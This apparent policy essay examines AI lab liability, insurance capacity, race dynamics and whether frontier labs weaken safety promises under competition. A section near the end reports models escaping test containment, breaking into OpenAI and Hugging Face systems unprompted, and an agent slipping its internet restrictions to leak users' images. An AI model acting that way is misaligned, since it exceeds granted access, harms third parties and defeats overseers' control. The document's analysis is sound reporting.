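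Comparable figures for the other labs are less complete. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but in February 2026 the company gave investors a lower spending target of around $600 billion by 2030. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of $132 billion in 2025, and its net assets are in the hundreds of billions. It also plans to raise $80 billion in outside money for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

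Tully wrote that Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion would make its market debut the second-largest, after SpaceX's. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News. But American law does not usually make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. If only a subsidiary were liable, victims might not be able to collect from a wealthy parent such as Alphabet or SpaceX.

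### What insurance would cover

Labs typically carry several kinds of liability insurance. Errors-and-omissions insurance can pay when a customer sues over faulty work, such as a bug that an AI agent put into the customer's software. General liability insurance can pay if a product containing the model injures someone or damages property, and a few cyber policies pay when a developer's mistake worsens a data breach. Few of these policies mention AI, but Trout found that insurance brokers expect them to cover most of the AI mishaps seen so far. Courts also tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor.

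Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude several sources of catastrophic loss: warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. An attack on power companies might not be covered at all, particularly if a foreign government was behind it. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue. In Trout's example, a data breach affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits, but a limit of $5 million per claim applies to all the lawsuits combined.

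Insurers have also been withdrawing from AI risk. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. By September 2026 the trend had gone far enough that *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposed four government interventions to build up the market. A company that loses its AI cover may use AI less, or it may carry on and leave its victims with fewer sources of compensation.

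Even willing insurers have limited money. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each. Some companies combine several, and Trout puts the ceiling for one company at $20 billion. A $1 trillion loss would be fifty times that. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion more in assets than they owe. A $1 trillion loss would consume nearly all of that money, which they also need for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

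Anthropic draws much the same conclusion in its prospectus. Nolan reports its warning that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity. Insurers might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely a disaster is. It is better evidence about the limits of insurance, because Anthropic knows what cover it has been able to buy.

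Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than a catastrophe would cause. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain costs for someone else without limit.

### Following the two losses

Suppose the lab in the example has roughly Anthropic's finances: $200 billion that creditors can reach, $441 billion in computing contracts it cannot cancel, and $1 billion in insurance that would pay out. Suppose also that a court orders it to pay for all the damage, an assumption that favors the victims.

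| Who pays | $20 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | $19 billion | $139 billion |
| The lab's insurers | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The state, the victims and their own insurers | $0 | $860 billion |

The lab could pay for the smaller attack out of cash and still have $181 billion. Its share price would presumably fall, but the victims would eventually get their money.

The larger attack would probably bankrupt the company. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral generally collect first. Victims and suppliers with broken contracts usually share what remains in proportion to their claims. The victims would be owed $999 billion after insurance and the suppliers $441 billion, so each group would get about 14 cents on the dollar. The suppliers would receive $61 billion that would otherwise go to victims. They would have to subtract from their claims whatever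 they could earn by renting the computers to someone else, but an AI catastrophe might leave few customers. Raising the insurance to Trout's ceiling of $20 billion would increase the victims' total only from $140 billion to $158 billion.

Victims might recover more if the lab's business survived. The California utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 after its equipment started deadly wildfires, and it settled with the victims for $13.5 billion, about half of it in its own shares. Victims of an AI disaster could also be paid in the lab's shares, but those shares would be worth little if customers had left or the government had ordered the models switched off.

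The lab's customers do not appear in the table because criminals carried out the attack. If a customer's own AI agent had done the damage, victims could sue that customer as well. Software contracts often limit what a customer can recover from the developer to around a year's fees, so the customer might bear most of the cost unless the lab had promised an indemnity. A small customer would be unable to pay even damages far below what the lab could cover.

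Some victims would have their own insurance against property damage or lost business, though those policies may have the same exclusions. Insurers that paid claims could sue the lab in the victims' place. Government would pay for the emergency response and much of the medical care. If the Treasury certified the attack as terrorism, an existing federal program would share insurers' losses, up to a yearly total of $100 billion, but only on insured damage. Further help would probably require an act of Congress, and the victims would bear the remaining losses.

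### Is judgment-proofness the main problem?

In later work on overcoming judgment-proofness, Weil treated the labs' inability to pay as the industry's main distortion, as did Trout in a 2024 paper on the lessons of nuclear power. Both recommended insurance as part of the remedy.

By December 2025 Trout had changed position and called the new conclusion a surprise. Trout's test was whether each lab could pay $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but most startups could not, although Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. OpenAI's ability to pay depended on whether its backers would put in more money or try to get out. xAI looked better able to pay because of Elon Musk's fortune, though this assumes Musk would choose to help, since a court could not normally make a shareholder pay. Trout also objected that the standard theory counts only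 a firm's current financial assets and ignores future profits.

The new figures strengthen Trout's case when damages are $20 billion. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in the earlier figures, and its value had grown 25-fold by the time its shares began trading. It could now pay the full $20 billion from cash. Smaller labs are still judgment-proof at that level, but most of the companies with the most capable models are not.

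Whether victims get paid and whether owners have enough to lose are separate problems, though the dispute tends to combine them. If Anthropic caused the $1 trillion loss, victims would collect about 14 percent of what they were owed. But if the disaster also destroyed the company, its shareholders would lose $1.5 trillion, which is more than the harm (*A* is larger than *H* in the earlier formula). Shareholders who were certain to lose everything in a catastrophe would have a strong reason to prevent one, even though victims would go mostly unpaid.

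A lab that causes a catastrophe might not be traced and ruined. Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and only an even chance of being traced and ruined afterward. Its shareholders' expected loss is $7.5 billion a year, while society's is $10 billion. Disasters can also be much larger. The lab's entire value is about 9 percent of the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States.

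A high share price can also push a lab toward risk. Much of Anthropic's value depends on continued growth, which it could lose by falling behind competitors. In a passage that Kahn quotes, the company says "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. If growth stalled, the share price could fall a long way while hundreds of billions in payments stayed fixed. Like the owners of an undercapitalized savings and loan, Anthropic's owners would then have little left to lose, which would give them a strong reason to gamble on a quick release.

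Trout is therefore right that the leading labs can pay for the disasters insurers could cover, and that a rule ensuring they could pay $20 billion would change little. Weil's concern still applies to smaller labs, to losses well above $1 trillion, and to any leading lab whose valuation collapses. Weil has also proposed charging labs for harms that no one could pay for afterward. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases where a model's misbehavior suggested that it might have caused a catastrophe, so that the lab would pay while it still had money.

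### Would the government step in?

A government could rescue the lab, pay its victims, or do both. Paying victims protects the lab's owners less than a rescue does, unless Congress restricts lawsuits in return.

Less than two weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage and created a fund for victims who agreed not to sue them. The public largely saw the airlines as victims too. A lab whose model had helped criminals attack the power grid would surely try to present itself as a victim as well.

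The main public dispute over federal backing for AI companies was mostly about bad investments. It began in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's data centers. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that other frontier labs would replace any that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

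Altman had also said in an interview that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He later said he meant disasters such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, and that he did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies. But even without such policies, AI companies would have implicit government backing if people generally expected the state to pay for the damage from such an attack.

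Sacks's argument that rivals would replace a failed lab is reasonable for customers, who can switch to another model, but weaker for suppliers. Besides the commitments to the four large companies, there is the debt of a financing vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found that the vehicle owes about $35 billion, of which the chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. In 2008, governments rescued banks partly because their failure would have hurt other firms. A government that rescued a lab for the same reason would protect lenders and chip companies first, and might leave the victims of the catastrophe with very little.

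A disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Trout warns, and politicians might then hesitate to rescue the lab that caused it. Voters may be more willing to help a lab that criminals exploited than one that had ignored its own safety tests. They could also demand generous relief for the victims but oppose any money for the company. That would leave its owners exposed to losses, but taxpayers would still pay much of the bill.

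Labs cannot count on political favor either. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan also lists nationalization among the political risks in the prospectus. A government that considered a lab's models too important to lose could take over the company and keep them running. The U.S. Constitution would require it to compensate the shareholders, but only for the company's value at the time, which might be low after a catastrophe.

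## Can a lab gain customers by taking more tail risk?

In theory, a lab can win customers by taking more tail risk if dropping a precaution makes its product better, cheaper or available sooner, and if buyers do not mind the added danger to other people. How much risk it will take depends on how much business it would win from its rivals and how much it would lose in a disaster.

### What precaution costs a lab

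Caution most obviously hurts a lab's sales by delaying releases. A lab that spends another month testing a finished model has to keep selling its old one, perhaps against a rival's newer model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warns that firms that delay releases for extra testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

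Other precautions make the product less useful to some customers. A model that refuses questions about dangerous viruses will refuse some vaccine researchers as well as would-be terrorists. A lab that offers its most capable model only to customers it has vetted gives up the revenue from everyone else.

Safety research also takes skilled staff and computing power. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) divides a lab's computing power among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, so more for one use leaves less for the others. Trout points out that a larger training run reliably improves a lab's model, while research into rare disasters may bring in no business.

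### When competition makes products safer

Some precautions pay for themselves. A company choosing between two coding agents can try both and count the bugs, and it will pay more for the agent that makes fewer because its own engineers would have to fix them. But the company cannot easily tell which of two models is more likely to help a stranger make a weapon, and it would face nearly the same danger whichever it bought.

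In the research that Trout reviews, competition can lead firms to spend more on product safety than is worthwhile for society. This can happen when products are so alike that a small improvement in safety takes many customers from rivals. But firms tend to take too little care when buyers cannot judge how safe a product is.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which one lab sells a model to several competing businesses. A travel agency, for example, might use the model in a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The agency bears the cost of the mistake, so it has a reason to pay for extra safety training. A safer chatbot also helps it take business from other agencies. Competition generally makes such businesses spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The lab may spend too little, because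 it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Strangers would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so the travel agencies would have little reason to pay for prevention either.

More competition can also reduce a lab's incentive to fund safety research, because much of the cost doesn't depend on how much the lab sells. Suppose a project costs 10 and saves a lab 1 in accident costs for every percent of the market it serves. A monopolist would save 100, and each of four equal labs would save 25. Each of 20 equal labs would save only 5, so none of them would fund the project alone. If rivals could copy the results, even the four labs might each wait for another to do the research.

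Factory pollution is a partial test of how competition affects harm to third parties, since it hurts neighbors rather than customers. According to Trout, the economists S. C. Farber and R. E. Martin found in 1986 that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, which suggests that competition makes firms less careful. Daniel Simon and Jeffrey Prince contradicted this in a 2016 study of toxic releases, and Trout considers the research too sparse for confident conclusions. Even a clear result might not apply to tail risks, because inspectors can measure factory emissions every year, while a lab can run a small risk of catastrophe for a long time without visible harm.

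### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs split a yearly profit of 100 equally, and each can spend 5 of its share on a precaution. If only one lab skips the precaution, its product becomes more attractive and it takes 20 of profit from its rival. Skipping also adds a 1 percent chance that the lab's model will do 5,000 of harm to outsiders. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of 50.

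Let *L* be what the lab itself would lose if its model caused the disaster. The table shows the lab's yearly profit minus its expected loss.

| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab takes the precaution | 45 | 25 |
| Lab skips it | 70 − 0.01*L* | 50 − 0.01*L* |

Skipping the precaution leaves the lab 25 better off before counting its expected loss, whatever the rival does. The lab saves 5, and it either takes 20 from a careful rival or avoids losing 20 to a careless one. It will therefore skip the precaution unless *L* exceeds 2,500. If precautions had no effect on market share, skipping would save only 5, and the threshold would be 500. Competition means a lab must have five times as much at stake before it will take the precaution.

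If *L* is between 500 and 2,500, both labs skip the precaution even though both would earn more if they both took it. With *L* at 1,000, each earns 40 instead of 45. Neither gains customers, because each lab's advantage cancels the other's. Labs can therefore be competing by taking risks even when their market shares are stable.

More generally, if a precaution costs *c*, shifts profit *s* to a rival that skips it, and reduces the probability of disaster by *p*, a lab will take the precaution only if

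*L* > (*c* + *s*) / *p*

The threshold is much higher for rarer disasters. If skipping the precaution adds only a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that would cause 50,000 in harm, society's expected loss is still 50. But a lab will now skip the precaution unless it would lose more than 25,000 in the disaster, which is 250 times the yearly profit of both labs combined.

Making labs pay for all the harm may not be enough if the market is close to winner-take-all. Suppose, in the original example, that a lab could take all 50 of its rival's profit by being the only one to skip the precaution. The threshold would rise to 5,500, more than the disaster would cost, so even a lab that expected to pay for all the harm would skip the precaution. If customers barely noticed the precaution, the threshold would stay close to 500.

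### Rivals, leaders and laggards

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and can choose any safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing.

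Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team reduces its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If the calculated safety level is more than 1, the teams take full care. With *μ* at 1, two teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. Two teams that mind losing only half as much take full care.

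Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. In the example with two teams that dread losing, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if they know their own capabilities or each other's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager revised part of this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They found that competitors take less risk overall when they can see one another's capabilities than when they know only their own, unless a tiny lead settles the race. This is because some learn that they are too far apart for cutting corners to change the result.

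Being ahead matters less in the market for AI models than in the race in *Racing to the Precipice*, because customers can divide their business among several labs and switch when a better model appears. A lab therefore gains less by skipping safety precautions. But several labs sell frontier models at once, so a disaster could come from a model other than the leader's.

Competitors close behind the leader may be the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to use a new technology. At each stage a state can wait, use a version it understands well, or use its most powerful version, which improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state far behind the leader usually waits, because even its most powerful version would give it little chance of winning. A state close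 behind uses its most powerful version if it would hate to lose, and the danger falls if it catches up. The commercial equivalent might be a lab near the frontier whose investors would abandon it if it slipped further.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which players who were losing a short, simplified race made riskier choices. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. The experiment also focused on risks to the players themselves. Much of the harm from a lab's risks could fall on other people, which would give the lab less reason to be careful than the players had.

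Stafford and colleagues also show that safer technology can increase the total danger. In one of their examples, two rivals that mind losing only a little always use their most powerful versions when each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above that level, the weaker rival may hold back, and above about 20 percent both may. An improvement that lowers the risk per attempt to just below 17 percent can make a disaster more likely overall, because the rivals stop holding back. Further improvements reduce the danger again.

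### Would a disaster that ruins every lab restrain them?

After a catastrophe, the whole industry might lose its customers or its freedom to operate. Suppose a disaster caused by either lab in the two-lab example costs each of them *L*. If both skip the precaution, each faces about a 2 percent chance of losing *L*, so both would gain from a binding agreement to take the precaution if *L* exceeds 250. Without an agreement, each still skips it unless *L* exceeds 2,500. The threshold is higher because each lab ignores its rival's loss, which doubles it, and competes for market share, which multiplies it by five.

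Gan applies this reasoning to three labs during a period of rapid progress, which begins when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time. The table's first column of figures shows how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard (the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe) for the labs to accept the delay.

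| How the labs set their pace | Reduction that justifies a month's delay | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule maximizes their combined payoff | 0.25 points | 69 months | 6% |
| Each chooses alone, but speed wins no business | 0.75 points | 55 months | 12% |
| Each chooses alone, and speed helps win the market | 8.3 points | 18 months | 75% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan then set the rewards for speed high enough to make labs race that fast, so the large effect of competition partly results from this choice. When Gan lowered the assumed chance of catastrophe to 25 percent, competition for the market explained 44 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65 percent. Both figures average two methods of calculation. In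 that case, the labs' neglect of one another's losses explained more of the gap than competition did.

In this model, one lab slowing down alone does not reduce the risk much. If one of the three labs slows to the pace that the common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three slow down, the chance falls to 6 percent.

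Requiring more safety work from every lab helps, but the labs partly offset it by racing faster. Raising the share of computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, while the share used for capability rises from 50 to 75 percent. Gan therefore does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to slow the race. Six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary agreement in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

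Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are somewhat more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because the two firms in their model watch each other and can respond. A firm may hold back because it expects its rival to speed up if it speeds up itself. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once either firm's technology advances beyond that knowledge. The firms restrain themselves without any government rule if the risk is high enough, and they race if it is low. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide their internal progress, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

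This result offers little reassurance about tail risks, because Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as the loss of the firms' own profits. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced and 5 percent if they kept pace with safety. Under the model's formula, holding back would be more profitable for them only if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 5 percent a year. Two firms that cooperated perfectly would therefore accept a 4 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, however much it harmed everyone else.

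*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the cost of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to race. If a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, and the result would be equally bad whoever deployed it, a lab that waits gives up the prize without avoiding the danger. The disagreement with Gan is over whether one lab's restraint reduces the total risk. It does if each lab's model adds a separate chance of disaster, but if the danger comes from the first system of a certain power, restraint may only change who builds it. A cost that falls only on the lab responsible would discourage racing in both cases, which is an argument for liability or a charge on each lab's own risk.

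### First-mover and survival motives

Trout argues that the race for market share and the fear of going out of business distort labs' decisions at least as much as limited liability does. Labs that expect enormous rewards for being first will put their money into whatever gets them there soonest. Startups that must keep growing to raise money fear falling behind more than they fear a catastrophe. As some evidence of such effects outside AI, Trout cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with thin operating margins, though these firms may simply have had less money for safety.

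The two-lab example partly supports Trout, since 20 of the 25 that a lab gains by skipping the precaution comes from its rival. But if the lab stood to lose the full 5,000, its expected loss of 50 would exceed the gain of 25. Limited liability reduces the lab's expected loss enough for a moderate competitive advantage to make skipping the precaution profitable. Friedman similarly describes the race as compounding the judgment-proof problem.

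A high share price does less to discourage a lab from taking catastrophic risks than it seems to. In the earlier example, the shareholders of a $1.5 trillion lab expected to lose $7.5 billion a year from the risk of catastrophe, or 0.5 percent of the company's value. They would come out ahead if taking the risk for a year made the lab worth 1 percent more. The same percentages apply to a lab worth $15 billion. As a lab's valuation rises, its potential gain from beating rivals grows along with its potential loss in a disaster.

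### How far the comparison with banking holds

Insured depositors ignore a bank's risks because the government guarantees their deposits. AI customers are indifferent to tail risk for other reasons, so the government cannot make them more careful by withdrawing a guarantee. A lab's lenders, suppliers and shareholders are more like a bank's uninsured creditors, since a ruinous disaster would cost them money. But shareholders also gain the most from rapid growth, and suppliers earn more when a lab buys more computing power.

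Labs and banks also benefit differently from taking risk. A bank that gambles can offer depositors more interest, and it can keep adding risky loans as long as deposits arrive. A lab that skips precautions gains only the money, time or customers it would have lost by taking them. If a better filter blocked weapons-related questions without annoying vaccine researchers, a lab would gain almost nothing by removing it. Technical progress can therefore reduce the temptation for labs to take risks, which has no close equivalent in banking.

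Customers can switch quickly in both banking and AI, since depositors can move their savings and many AI customers pay by usage. But a lab needs enough computing power to serve new customers, and its lead may last only until a rival's next release. During the savings and loan crisis, careful Texas banks could keep their deposits by paying more interest, which reduced their profits but didn't require them to gamble. A careful lab could likewise cut its prices, but to match a rival's release date, it might have to drop the same tests the rival dropped.

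The owners of a leading lab have far more to lose than the owners of a thinly capitalized bank, at least while the lab keeps growing. But bad loans usually become apparent within a few years, when borrowers stop paying. A lab that runs a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding one for a decade, and during that time it could look better managed than its careful rivals.

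## Do frontier labs trade safety for market share?

Competition has led frontier labs to weaken some of their safety promises, and they largely admit it. There is also decent evidence that they have shortened safety tests, though competition may not be the only reason. There is only weak evidence that less careful labs take customers from more careful ones, mainly because labs change their models, prices and safeguards at the same time.

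### What the labs have written about rivals

The best evidence is in the labs' own safety policies, voluntary documents that set out how a lab will test and restrict models that could cause a catastrophe. The passages where a lab writes that it might lower its standards are more believable than most of what companies publish about safety, because the lab gains little good publicity from them.

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote made an exception if a rival had already passed a danger threshold without such safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible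 Scaling Policy* (2026), says of the industry-wide measures, which are more demanding, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's reason is that if one lab paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The term roughly means a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them. It makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind, which is when keeping a precaution loses a lab customers in the two-lab example. Anthropic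 says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also made the change because it had found its old lists of required controls too rigid and no longer thought it could specify years ahead which tests would reveal a danger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, judged that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies but "doesn't seem wrong".

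Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the rewrite doesn't prove that it has skipped a particular precaution to keep up with a rival. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to become too expensive.

The timing of an earlier change is more suspicious. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic said the main danger from such a model was that many users might get around its restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal it added little to the risk. That may well be right, but a lab that could not meet the broader standard before its launch date would also have had reason to narrow it.

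OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another lab has developed or released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, and remain more protective than the other lab. It says the last condition is meant to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out the clause allowing OpenAI to lower its safeguards.

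OpenAI has promised to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell if it is used. But a less noticed passage lets rivals influence ordinary release decisions too, with no separate announcement. Under it, the internal group that reviews each model must consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", including other labs' safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar provision. One factor in whether Google accepts a model's remaining risk is whether equally capable public models have few safeguards, since then "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what other labs apply to similar models. The text has become firmer in one respect, however. In early 2025 Google wrote that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether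 other organizations adopted similar rules, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) no longer includes that sentence in the same passage.

| Lab | How a rival's behavior can matter | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it is well ahead or all its close rivals are careful | It may still choose to pause in other cases |
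| OpenAI | It may lower its safeguards if a rival has a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones | It must announce this, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | It may count other models' weak safeguards as a reason to release its own | It must still judge the remaining risk acceptable |

The marginal-risk argument makes sense for a single decision, but the added risks accumulate across labs. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second unguarded model may add little. Suppose one careless release raises the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe to 1 percent, and each further lab that drops its safeguards adds 0.1 percentage points. Four more labs could each decide that its own contribution was negligible, although each would add $1 billion a year to society's expected loss. Once all four had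 dropped their safeguards, a lab that restored them alone would remove only 0.1 points, so by the same argument it would have little reason to do so. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this process, but the least careful lab would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund think a lab should be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it may not keep, but they worry that others will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

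### Have labs cut their testing short?

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its catastrophic-risk tests for a later model, GPT-4o, into one week that May, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

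More evidence emerged in April 2025. On April 11, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups now had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months. On April 14, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, arguing that the model was not at the frontier. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* describes the criticism that followed. The next day, OpenAI published its clause about rivals in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which also described a growing set of automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence" of releases.

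Other labs were late with their reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published a safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August.

Several of these cases have innocent explanations. Automated tests can do in hours what took people weeks. Labs also release smaller updates more often, and a week of testing a small update may be as thorough as months of testing a new generation of models. A late report does not mean the tests were late. The newspapers also relied heavily on unnamed sources. The account of the two-month discovery is harder to explain, because days of testing could not have found an ability that took two months to notice unless the methods had improved a great deal.

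It is also hard to show that rivals caused the hurry. The one direct statement about timing came in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This shows that a rival's launch led OpenAI to move its schedule forward, but OpenAI could have saved the time on product work or marketing instead of testing.

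The evidence on staffing is similarly uncertain. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### When the tests themselves did harm

In the summer of 2026, labs' models broke into other organizations' computers during security tests. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards on its models to test how well they could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models escaped their containment area and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between July and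 September, and CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed others.

These are small examples of third-party harm. In another OpenAI incident, an agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes this account to TechCrunch.

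However, the incidents are poor evidence that labs traded safety for customers. They happened during tests or training, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during the kind of test that a careless lab would skip. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A lab with no rivals could make the same mistake. Competition may still have contributed, since monitoring costs money and a hurried lab has less time to question its assumptions, but OpenAI has published nothing that establishes whether it did.

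The episode does give a rare measure of the burden a precaution imposes. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power a job requires, and the company has made it compulsory for one stage of training its most capable models and for some uses of its Astra model. Because OpenAI spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, this puts it at a substantial disadvantage to any rival that skips the monitoring. OpenAI accepted that disadvantage without waiting for its rivals, but only after a model had escaped.

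### What the labs and their staff say about the pressure

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that automation. The letter's 1,386 signers include Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, two of OpenAI's co-founders.

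Employees of AI companies often own shares that would lose value if growth slowed, so a public letter in which some of them ask to make a slowdown possible carries some weight. But the signers are self-selected and may not represent their colleagues, and the letter asks for research into tools for slowing down, which requires no financial sacrifice from them yet.

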